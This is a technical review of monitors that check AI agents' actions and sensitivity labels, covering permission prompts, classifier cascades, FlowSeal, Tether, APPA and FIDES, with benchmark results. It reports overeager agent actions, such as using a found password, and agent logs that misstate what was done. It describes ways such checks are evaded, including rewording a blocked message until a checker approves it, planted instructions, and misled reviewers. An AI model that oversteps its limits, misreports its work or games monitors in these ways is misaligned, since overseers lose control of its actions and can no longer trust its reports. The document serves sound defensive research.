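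These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. General warnings about leaks probably won't make a manager read prompts more carefully. But developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) less often approved four risky types of action without looking closely, which suggests that giving people something concrete to check helps.

Fatigue only partly explains repeated approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may reflect delivery pressure as well as habit, and so may not show growing trust. A manager who needs the caterer's answer by noon is under similar pressure to approve. A monitor therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that its flags are false.

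One response to habitual approval is to measure it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. For sensitivity flags, a company could occasionally insert a reset request for an item that is certainly confidential, with the actual release disabled. If reviewers refused 59 such requests in a row, the company could be 95% confident that they wrongly approve fewer than 5%, provided the planted requests look like real ones. Anthropic's testers would almost certainly have wrongly approved the first or second planted request.

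### Asking less often

If attention runs out, a monitor that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model of a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges a request reliably after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. Turan applied this model to 125 labeled agent actions. With C = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent.

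Turan acknowledges that the shape of this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and no people took part. Anthropic's testers did get worse with time, as Turan assumed. But they also approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, when Turan's modeled reviewer would have caught everything, so shorter queues would not have prevented those approvals.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) gives experimental evidence that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In a simulated day, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent that took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which cut the average number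 of prompts from 18 to 10.9.

The group that answered every prompt blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, while the group with standing rules blocked 39.6%. People in the second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. In 56 cases, a person received a prompt for an action they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them.

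The two approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people with standing rules saw only the actions their rules sent back to them. Still, all groups reported feeling in control, so a reviewer's sense of control is poor evidence that the review works.

A better way to ask the user less often is to remove unnecessary questions. RTBAS, the system from Zhong and colleagues, asks only when a call would break the information-flow policy. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the history that the next call depends on. RTBAS then hides every part whose label is more restrictive than those of the relevant parts, and the call takes on only the relevant parts' labels. If the office agent has read payroll and then writes an unrelated email, RTBAS hides the payroll text from the model, so the payroll label need not block the email.

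Zhong and colleagues tested this on 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking. Asking before every call produced needless requests in 29.7% of the tasks. This fell to 8.1% with a language model as the screener, and to 16.2% with a screener based on the model's attention scores (a measure of which text influenced the output). Both versions failed to ask in 10.8% of tasks where they should have. Zhong and colleagues argue that such mistakes can only make the task fail and can't leak data, because the model never sees what the screener left out.

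The 8.1% figure is only three of 37 tasks, and no person answered the prompts. When every request was refused, the agent still completed 40% to 43% of the tasks, so not every call needed approval.

Prudentia is an agent design from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, that gives the agent the rules in advance so that it can plan around them. Kolluri and colleagues measure human involvement in two ways. The first is the total number of calls that need a person's approval, added up over the tasks the agent completes. The second is the share of tasks completed with at most *k* such interventions:

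TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k interventions) / (number of tasks)

TCR stands for "task completion rate", and TCR@0 is therefore the share that needs no human at all. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% |
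| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks. FIDES, the planner from Costa and colleagues on which Prudentia is built, needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%. The approval counts have to be read alongside the completion rates, because an agent that fails more tasks has fewer approvals to count. Both measures assume that a person would approve every call in a successful run, so they show how much reviewing is left but not how well people do it.

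Prudentia reduces the number of approvals partly through endorsement. If an outside email lists ten errands, a user can approve ten separate actions, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry out all ten. But if the user endorses the email without noticing an instruction that someone planted in it, later prompts won't give them another chance to stop it.

Kolluri and colleagues considered adding the same shortcut for declassification but decided against it. They argue that people should approve individual calls because whether private data may go out depends heavily on the situation. This argument doesn't cover false labels such as the holiday calendar's, because no private data is involved.

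### Approvals that cover more than the reviewer meant

A manager who tires of approving emails to the caterer may look for a "don't ask again" button. In an agent monitor, that button would release all later emails to the caterer. If the agent read the payroll file a month later, it could email that data to the caterer without review, even though the manager meant to trust the caterer only with lunch orders.

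Many Claude Code users already grant permissions this broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules for interpreters such as Python at another 43%. The interpreter rules are nearly as broad, since a Python command can run any program written in Python. In addition, 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

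These permissions also last longer than a user might expect. According to Anthropic's documentation, "don't ask again" for a shell command applies to all future sessions in the same code repository, while a similar approval for file edits ends with the session. Even the rest of the session may be too long to keep a sensitivity flag cleared, because the agent can read new data a minute after the approval.

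Users often choose these shortcuts to avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains.

The strictest safeguard makes each approval valid for only one exact call, and a later section examines trials of this design. Claude Code has partial safeguards. It offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow, and an "allow" rule can't override a "deny" rule. Auto mode also ignores permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code. A "deny" rule for payroll data could therefore still apply after any number of hurried approvals, if the monitor attaches the rule to the data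 rather than to a recipient.

Yan suggests a compromise in which the software detects repeated approvals and proposes a narrower standing rule for the user to confirm. This could work for the holiday calendar if the proposed rule named the calendar and its source. A rule learned only from the manager's clicks would automatically allow whatever the manager had been approving out of habit.

### Reliance on the agent's own account

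An agent usually knows more about its session than the reviewer does, so its explanation is the easiest thing to read, but it can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with a web-browsing agent. In one session, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

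In the final study, a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions let people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found something similar with 36. Its participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and their confidence was about the same whether or not they found the problem.

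Judging a reset request often requires checking where the information came from. For example, an agent may describe an email as containing "only public holiday dates" when it took one of the dates from the confidential list of closing days. The email would look consistent with the description, so the manager could find the mistake only by seeing which file each date came from.

The monitor should therefore build the prompt from its own records. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a trusted recorder logs each actual call and its effects, and tracks which files the agent used to make each new one. The prompt quotes the user's restriction word for word and links each stated consequence to the events behind it. RTBAS can also show the user which category of private data a call would release, which is useful because someone may be willing to share a card number with an airline but not a social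 security number. But RTBAS's labels matched the true categories exactly in only 57% to 70% of calls, depending on the screener.

Records that the agent can't alter may still be incomplete. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues detected 107, missed 7 and reported 6 as unknown. A reviewer who trusted the monitor's account would have had no warning about the 7 missed violations. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people catch deliberately wrong summaries, which their own experiment did not test.

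These results also suggest that the monitor should send unknown cases to a person and state what evidence is missing. If it can't trace where the lunch notes came from, the prompt should mark their source as unknown, because an empty list would look the same as a clean record.

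## Measurements of re-labeling by a stronger model

A second model, rather than a person, can examine each flag. In the usual cascade, a fast labeler checks everything and flags broadly, and a slower one re-examines only what the first one flagged. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for checks like this in their coding agents. Those checks decide whether an action may run, not whether a file is sensitive, so the comparison to sensitivity flags is only an analogy.

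### How a cascade changes the two error rates

Suppose the first labeler flags a share *a* of harmless items and misses a share *m* of sensitive ones. The second labeler then clears a share *f* of the false flags and a share *t* of the true ones. Together they have

false-positive rate = a × (1 − f)
false-negative rate = m + (1 − m) × t

The false-positive rate can fall almost to zero if *f* is close to 1. The false-negative rate can never fall below *m*, because the second labeler doesn't receive the items that the first one missed. If the first labeler labels the payroll file harmless, the file stays unflagged even if the second labeler is perfect. Developers therefore tune the first labeler to flag too much, since the second can remove the surplus flags.

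The timing of the second check also matters when the flag is sticky. Running the check before the monitor records *sensitive* keeps a false mark on the holiday calendar out of the trace, so the lunch notes never inherit it. If the check runs hours later, after the manager complains about a blocked email, the monitor has to trace and recompute everything derived from the calendar. Checking early delays every flagged read a little but avoids many resets.

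### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives error rates for both stages of a working cascade. The fast stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the reasoning stage gets the same prompt, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning before the verdict. Both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the "stronger" labeler was the same model allowed to reason before answering.

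The results, published in March 2026, cover three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from employees' work | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data-leak attempts | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

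An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized, such as using a password the agent happened to find. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The synthetic attempts included sending sensitive data to outside addresses and pushing code to untrusted repositories.

The table also shows how often the reasoning stage cleared each kind of flag:

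- False flags: (8.5 − 0.4) / 8.5 = 95%
- True flags on overeager actions: (17 − 6.6) / (100 − 6.6) = 11%
- True flags on data-leak attempts: (5.7 − 1.8) / (100 − 1.8) = 4%

In numbers of actions, the reasoning stage cleared about 810 of 850 false flags and 39 of 982 true flags on data-leak attempts. The 11% is much less certain because it comes from only about five wrongful clearings among some 49 flags, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 22%. (The 6.6% is also odd, since it doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52. It may be an average over several runs.)

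The example office assumed a second check that cleared 95% of false flags and 10% of true ones, which is close to the result for overeager actions. If the check cleared only 4% of true flags, the rate for data-leak attempts, it would wrongly clear about 19 flags instead of 47. Clearing flags would then be worthwhile as long as one wrongful clearing did less harm than about 190 wrong blocks, instead of 76.

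Low error rates per action still add up when flags are sticky. If its errors were independent, a labeler that wrongly marked 0.4% of harmless reads would put a false flag on 18% of harmless 50-read sessions, and one that wrongly marked 8.5% would flag 99% of them. Auto mode can tolerate the remaining errors because a block doesn't affect later actions. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue, so a false positive leads to one retry. Anthropic notes that the same rate would seriously hamper long tasks if every false positive ended the session. A sticky flag comes close to ending the session for an agent whose work depends on email.

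The 0.4% also suggests that auto mode didn't outscore the 1,053 testers just by blocking everything. But the comparison with the testers used a later version, and the classifier has changed considerably since March.

The March figures describe an old version of the classifier. By August, Anthropic had added explicit rules for secrets and confidential data, and a check on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Under the new rules, the classifier should never approve sending private data outside, even if the user asks. By November, the default model was Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's documentation described a server-side review that denies any action that gets no verdict.

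Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before the August improvements and 7% after. Anthropic achieved this mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. It did not report whether false positives rose as a result. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, but the share of blocks that were mistaken is unknown.

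### What the classifier receives

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its tools. The agent's text could contain a persuasive but wrong justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. Outsiders' instructions usually enter through tool results.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input. This made the classifier worse on the overeager actions, possibly because the agent's framing can influence the verdict more when the record is longer. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

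Withholding outside text fits the theory of robust declassification, but a sensitivity labeler can't copy the design completely, because it would see the request to open the holiday calendar but none of the dates in it. The calendar's name and address might be enough to identify it as public, but a file called "notes" could contain anything. Similarly, if the agent cancels a job by number, auto mode's classifier can't tell whether the number came from a real lookup or the agent made it up.

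In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Changes to the prompt didn't solve this without doing more harm than good.

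An office agent could run into the same problem. If the manager had written "sort out lunch with the caterer", a second labeler might treat that as permission to send the confidential closing dates. The obvious protection is to ask the labeler only whether the item is sensitive. The answer doesn't depend on what the manager wants, so the labeler has no evidence of consent to misread. This would probably prevent many of the errors behind the 11%, though a labeler that reads documents will make other errors.

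### OpenAI's reviewing agent

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can use, takes the place of the first labeler. Actions inside the sandbox run without review, and a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewer approved 713 of them.

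The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, so it would have released 9.7%, close to the 11% for auto mode. It also approved 99.1% of requests from real work that users had approved, but this is an imperfect measure of false alarms because users approve some things they shouldn't. Like the later stage of any cascade, the reviewer examines only what is passed to it, so it never checks a harmful action that stays inside the sandbox.

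Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user intended. This directly supports using a stronger model as the second labeler, but they give no figures for the improvement.

### A checker that compares messages with protected records

FlowSeal is a monitor that checks whether a particular message contains anything from a protected record, which is closer to the office manager's question. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, designed it for personal assistants that hold private data and answer messages from other people. Each sensitive record is registered with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it. This information can come from the source, such as a document's access list, so no model has to guess what is sensitive.

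Code outside the agent's model intercepts every outgoing message. Messages to trusted recipients go out, and messages to blacklisted ones don't. For anyone else, the rule is that content *c* may go to destination *d* only if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

where ℓ gives the label and ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". Once the agent has read a protected record, its messages to unknown recipients always fail the first condition, so everything depends on *declassify*.

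This function makes a separate call to a language model, giving it the full text of the relevant protected records and the exact proposed message. It returns SAFE if nothing in the message could be derived from the records, and BLOCKED if the message reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarizes any of them. It gives no explanation, because an explanation could reveal part of a record. SAFE releases only that message and leaves the flag set, so the function has much less power than a "clear" button.

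Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can reach an unauthorized recipient only if the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The checker is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and the guarantee depends on the checker's accuracy.

One experiment replaced the checker with fixed answers to measure what the checker contributes. It used 105 attack scenarios and 105 harmless tasks, each run three times. None of the harmless tasks required protected data.

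| Checker's answer | Sensitive items leaked under one attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

"Always BLOCKED" behaves like the permanent sticky flag. It made the assistant useless because every recipient was unknown and the records' owners ignored all requests for permission. Using the model's verdict restored most of the lost usefulness and prevented nearly all of the leaks. The small leak under "Always BLOCKED" suggests that differences of about one percentage point are noise, or that some leaks bypassed the checker. Across the study's eight attacks, 0% to 3.3% of sensitive items leaked.

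A separate test covered cases where the owner was willing to release the data. FlowSeal delivered the data in 32.7% of these cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defenses, partly because the assistant asked for permission less often with FlowSeal. A manager who wants the caterer to know about one Friday might therefore still have the email blocked.

The checker sometimes missed protected facts that the assistant had paraphrased or embedded in longer sentences, and it sometimes blocked messages that named a record without revealing its contents. In one case, a health detail leaked because nobody had registered it as a protected record, just as a cascade misses whatever its first labeler misses.

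Shim and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the default model and did not test a stronger model as the checker. Their results support giving the second check a narrow question and its own inputs, but don't show how much a stronger model would add.

For the office agent, such a checker would fix only some of the wrong blocks. It would probably release the email with the street address, which contains nothing from the calendar. But it takes the labels as given, so it would probably still block the email to the caterer. That email uses a date from the calendar, which the monitor has wrongly registered as protected.

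### Tether's file searches

Tether, the monitor for shell commands, tracks which files a command touches but doesn't read their contents. It runs each proposed command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the requests the command makes to the operating system. It uses these requests to work out which files the command read, wrote or sent. It keeps the changes only if the policy allows them.

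Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of software tasks. Tether blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%), for these reasons:

- In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected file that the task hadn't asked it to change.
- In seven, it contacted an outside server that the task hadn't declared.
- In 17, a command such as a search through the whole disk opened secret files, whether or not it used their contents.

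They consider the blocks in the first two groups reasonable and think a monitor could replace them with questions to the user. The 17 searches are the closest match to a false sensitivity flag and make up about 1% of the harmless runs.

The same replay tested auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy written into its instructions:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
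|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given the policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 9.7% is higher than the 0.4% from March partly because it is measured per run instead of per action. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a run with about 25 reviewed actions would have roughly a 9.7% chance of at least one wrong block. The test also used a newer model and unfamiliar tasks. Auto mode's default rules blocked 35.3% of harmless runs in one collection and 5.7% in the other, so neither average would predict the rate in a particular office.

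Giving auto mode the policy removed almost two thirds of its wrong blocks, but auto mode then missed eight more harmful runs. It could also give different verdicts when repeated on the same run, while Tether applies fixed rules to the actions it infers.

The comparison favors Tether because Sistla and colleagues refined its policy by testing it on benchmark runs and counted only runs in which Tether could trace every action. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other can't be judged without a model that inspects content.

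### Whether reading the content would help

For the 17 searches, a second labeler could compare the search results with the secret files. If nothing from the files appears in the results, the agent has probably learned little from those files. An ordinary program may be able to make this comparison, because many search tools can print the file name beside each matching line. Tether runs the command in isolation first, so a monitor could in principle check the results before the agent receives them.

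Even an empty search result can reveal information. If the agent searches the payroll file for a colleague's name and finds nothing, it learns that the name isn't there. A monitor could avoid this by leaving secret files out of broad searches, so there would be no flag to clear.

Content is less useful when the label is in dispute, because the confidential list of closing days can look as ordinary as the public calendar. A second labeler should therefore also receive the access list or the result of trying to fetch the content without a login. Auto mode improved after it received more facts about repositories, which also suggests that such context helps.

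### Risks of adding a second labeler

Re-labeling with a stronger model doesn't help if neither model has the information it needs. In the Tether comparison, auto mode missed harmful behavior inside scripts when the command line didn't show what the script would do, and a stronger model given the same command line would have the same problem.

Text from outsiders is harder to handle when it is part of the data being judged. Shim and colleagues found a related weakness in PrivacyChecker, another defense, which asks a model to judge whether each flow of information is appropriate. In a small test with real email and document accounts, the model relied partly on wording from the attacker's page and approved releases it should have refused. Under this attack, 34.7% of sensitive items leaked with PrivacyChecker and none leaked with FlowSeal.

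FlowSeal's checker doesn't receive the conversation, but protected records and proposed messages can also contain outsiders' text. Limiting the answer to one word doesn't solve this, because the single word SAFE is all an attacker needs. The study also excluded planted instructions of the "ignore your rules" kind, so its low leak rates don't cover them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled their reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees. (APPA addresses this by limiting what a classifier may grant, whatever it reads.)

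If verdicts vary, an agent can also get a leak approved by asking repeatedly. In one FlowSeal trace, the assistant rewrote a blocked message more vaguely and asked the checker about it in advance. The checker labeled it SAFE but then blocked it when the assistant tried to send it. The later verdict prevented a leak, but the verdicts could have come in the opposite order and let the message through.

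Auto mode hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if nobody is available. OpenAI's system also stops after repeated denials. A sensitivity monitor would need a session limit below 20, because if the second labeler wrongly clears 4% of true flags and each attempt is independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds.

The second labeler also receives the sensitive data. FlowSeal's checker gets the full text of the relevant records each time it judges a message, so one payroll file could go to it dozens of times in a day. If another company runs the model, each of these checks sends payroll data outside the office. The monitor should therefore treat the labeler as a destination with its own permissions, and its operator needs rules on what the logs keep. Payroll data may then have to go to a weaker model that the company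 runs itself instead of the strongest one available. For items like the calendar, the monitor can check the access list and the public copy first, and send the text to another model only if those are inconclusive.

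## Benchmark trials of narrow release and isolation

An agent can often finish its work without anyone clearing the flag. FlowSeal, the message checker from Shim and colleagues, already works this way, because its SAFE verdict releases one message and leaves the flag set. In the notation of the earlier rules, such a design adds an exception for one exact email *e*:

□(send(e) → (¬◆sensitive ∨ approved(e)))

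The exception covers only that email. Other designs keep sensitive data out of the main conversation, so the flag is never set there. Researchers have tested both approaches on benchmarks, mostly to see how well agents work when the labels are correct.

### How APPA handles a blocked call

APPA, the monitor from Kravchenko and colleagues, labels each conversation with a list of people who may read its contents and a level of trust. Each new result can shorten the list or lower the trust, but can never lengthen the list or raise the trust. If the office agent starts with a conversation that anyone may read and then opens the calendar, which is labeled {staff}, the label for the whole conversation becomes {staff}, and the caterer may no longer read it.

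APPA checks each call twice. Before the call runs, the monitor uses the tool's declared effect to work out what the label would be afterwards, and tests the call against that label. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one test scenario, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to outside lawyers. A monitor that tested only the current label would allow the call, because the conversation is still clean. After the call, the monitor checks the actual result before admitting it to the conversation, since a tool may return something its declaration didn't cover.

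If a read would shorten the list of readers, the agent must explicitly accept the shorter list or find another way to proceed. The office agent makes this choice just before it opens the calendar, while it can still avoid the flag.

When the monitor blocks a call, it lists possible remedies. As noted earlier, further reading never helps if the problem is who may receive the data. Opening a document with the reader list A replaces the current list R with R ∩ A, which can't add the caterer. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that, within their system, only three mechanisms can get past such a restriction:

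| Mechanism | What it does | Office example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Allows one exact call and changes no label | The manager approves the email to the caterer, word for word | Each authority has a fixed mandate, and the next email needs a new ruling |
| Sanitizer | Produces a cleaned copy with its own label | A program copies one date out of the list of closing days | The policy fixes which labels it accepts and which it may give |
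| Cast | Gives unlabeled data a label when a check needs one | A program looks up who can already open an unlabeled file | A ceiling sets the loosest label it may give |

A ruling can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model, and is only as reliable as its source. A sanitizer has to run before the original enters the conversation, because the label can't rise again afterwards. In one test scenario, the agent must find the name of a new employee's "onboarding buddy" in a personnel file and email only that name. A redaction program removes the other personal details first.

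The ceiling on a cast restricts good classifiers as well as bad ones. If the ceiling for the whole file server were "staff only", no cast could make the holiday calendar public, however strong the evidence.

Other blocks have other remedies. If company policy requires a logged clearance before contract terms go out, for example, the agent can log one and try again. The monitor searches for a sequence of remedies that would let the call through, and it will find one if the policy provides for one. But the search doesn't cover changes in the outside world, such as someone widening a document's access list, so correcting the calendar's access list would not appear among the remedies.

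### Isolated branches

APPA can also keep risky data out of the main conversation. The agent starts a child branch, a temporary copy that receives the conversation so far and the parent's current label. Whatever the child reads tightens the child's label and leaves the parent's alone. With the holiday calendar, this could work as follows:

1. The agent needs to know whether Friday is a public holiday. The monitor warns that opening the calendar would remove every outside reader.
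2. The agent starts a child and fixes the form of the answer in advance, in this case yes or no.
3. The child opens the calendar, and its label shrinks to {staff}.
4. The child answers "yes". The monitor confirms that the answer has the right form, gives it whatever label the policy allows, and discards the child's conversation.
5. If the policy lets that answer go to anyone, the parent's label hasn't changed. The parent can email both the caterer and the client.

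The permitted forms of answer include yes or no, numbers within a range and choices from a fixed list, but not free text. This leaves almost no room for planted instructions to reach the parent, but a child that has read planted text can still give a wrong answer in a permitted form.

Even an answer in a restricted form can reveal a secret. If the child reads the confidential list of closing days and the question is whether the office closes on Friday, the single word "yes" is the secret. Yes-or-no answers can also be combined. Nine are enough to identify one date out of 366, and 20 can determine a salary below a million dollars to the nearest dollar. A restricted answer therefore protects a secret only if someone has judged what the question reveals and limited how many answers can come from the same item.

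For this reason, APPA does not treat the form check as permission to release. Only the policy can give the answer a wider label. If it does not and the parent accepts the answer anyway, the parent's label also shrinks to {staff}, and the monitor will block both emails. Someone must therefore decide beforehand that a yes or no from the calendar may go to anyone. This decision is easy for a public calendar but could be a serious mistake for the closing list, and a false label prevents the monitor from distinguishing the two.

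The branch also has to start before the read, because it can prevent a flag but cannot clear an existing one. If the parent has opened the calendar, any child inherits the tightened label, because a child with a clean label could send out everything the parent had read. *Agent libOS* follows the same principle by keeping labels on messages between an agent's processes.

Discarding a branch deletes its conversation but doesn't undo its actions. If the child emailed the caterer under a ruling, the caterer still has the email. APPA records each completed action in a log that parent and child share, so a rule that allows only one such email still counts the child's. But the log depends on what the tools report, so if the email went out and the mail tool returned an unclear result, the log would not count it and the rule could allow a second copy.

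### Hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES, the planner from Costa and colleagues, hides individual tool results instead of whole stretches of work. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data under a name such as `#calendar_0` and shows the model only the name, so the conversation's label stays the same. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the content when the call runs. Each part of a call has its own label, so a policy can set different conditions for an email's recipient and its text.

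As with FlowSeal, hiding the calendar would keep its false label off the street-address email. The email to the caterer would still carry the label because it would include a date from `#calendar_0`.

A model that needs information about hidden data can query a second model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. FIDES adds the format to the answer's label, so a policy can allow a yes or no where it would block free text. This method has the same weakness as a branch's restricted answer. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying secret data to a public place. The agent's choice of actions, such as whether it sends an email, can still reveal the data.

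Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, using GPT-4o. With policy checks on, no attack truly succeeded against any of the planners. The share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack varied much more:

| Tasks | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
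| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where few tasks required hiding data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel figure to 68%.

These results don't show how well FIDES would handle sensitivity flags, because in this test it created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data. The gains therefore come from avoiding trust restrictions. The version Microsoft released for developers in May 2026, announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), tracks both trust and confidentiality labels. It automatically hides untrusted content, but Microsoft describes hiding confidential results as a possibility for finer-grained labels. So a trusted calendar labeled "private" would probably enter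 the conversation and restrict it.

Another way to stop labels from spreading is to keep only those that influenced the answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) looks for a less restricted set of inputs that supports nearly the same answer, then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone. As with RTBAS's screener, a wrong estimate can spoil the answer but can't leak the omitted data. In over 85% of agent cases tested with Llama 2 models, this method found a less restrictive label than asking the model which inputs mattered. It assumes that the original labels are correct, so it too would free only the street-address email. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates influence from how much small changes in the input affect the model's output.

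### Trials of APPA and FIDES

Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their trials partly because newer models resist its attacks even without defenses. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 undefended runs, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. AgentDojo's tasks also tend to end soon after the risky read, so they can't be used to test whether an agent can carry on afterwards.

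The team used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 security tasks, and Bench-Corp, its own set of 20 office workflows. One Bench-Corp task closely resembles the flag problem. The agent must check a confidential personnel record, log the check, and then send a routine update to the whole company.

The 6,600 episodes covered three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash), five configurations and five repetitions. Half used ordinary prompts and half used "chaos" prompts, which encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data. Programs checked which actions had actually taken effect, so no model acted as judge. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt, and no attack succeeded in its 1,320 episodes. Combining the three models and both kinds of prompt gives these totals:

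| Configuration | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeded | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 89.2% | 0% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Permissive policy, for comparison | 91.0% | 32.8% | 89.7% | 36.7% |
| FIDES, labels and checks only | 40.5% | 31.7% | 66.4% | 14.4% |
| FIDES, with hiding and a separate model | 41.0% | 31.2% | 47.4% | 8.6% |

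The attacks could work, but they succeeded in only about a third of the permissive runs' episodes, even with little to stop them. Many of APPA's 1,320 episodes were therefore not a hard test. If all 1,320 were independent, zero successes would put the true rate of successful attacks below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But the episodes repeat only 44 task designs, and counting each design once raises that limit to 6.6%.

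APPA's protection lowered task success by less than two percentage points on Bench-Corp and by almost 19 on AgentThreatBench. Most of the failures on AgentThreatBench were in tasks about poisoned memory, where APPA completed 146 of 300. Some of these failures were a side effect of restricted answers. In three of the ten memory tasks, the agent usually gave a correct answer in the required form, but the scoring program checked for an exact phrase.

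Two further tests with GPT-5.6 Luna removed parts of APPA. The full system completed 88.0% of Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without remedy plans. No attacks succeeded in any of the three setups. Blocking alone was therefore enough to stop these attacks, but most of the completed work depended on the ways of recovering from a block. The drop would probably differ in size in other workplaces, because the team designed Bench-Corp to exercise these mechanisms.

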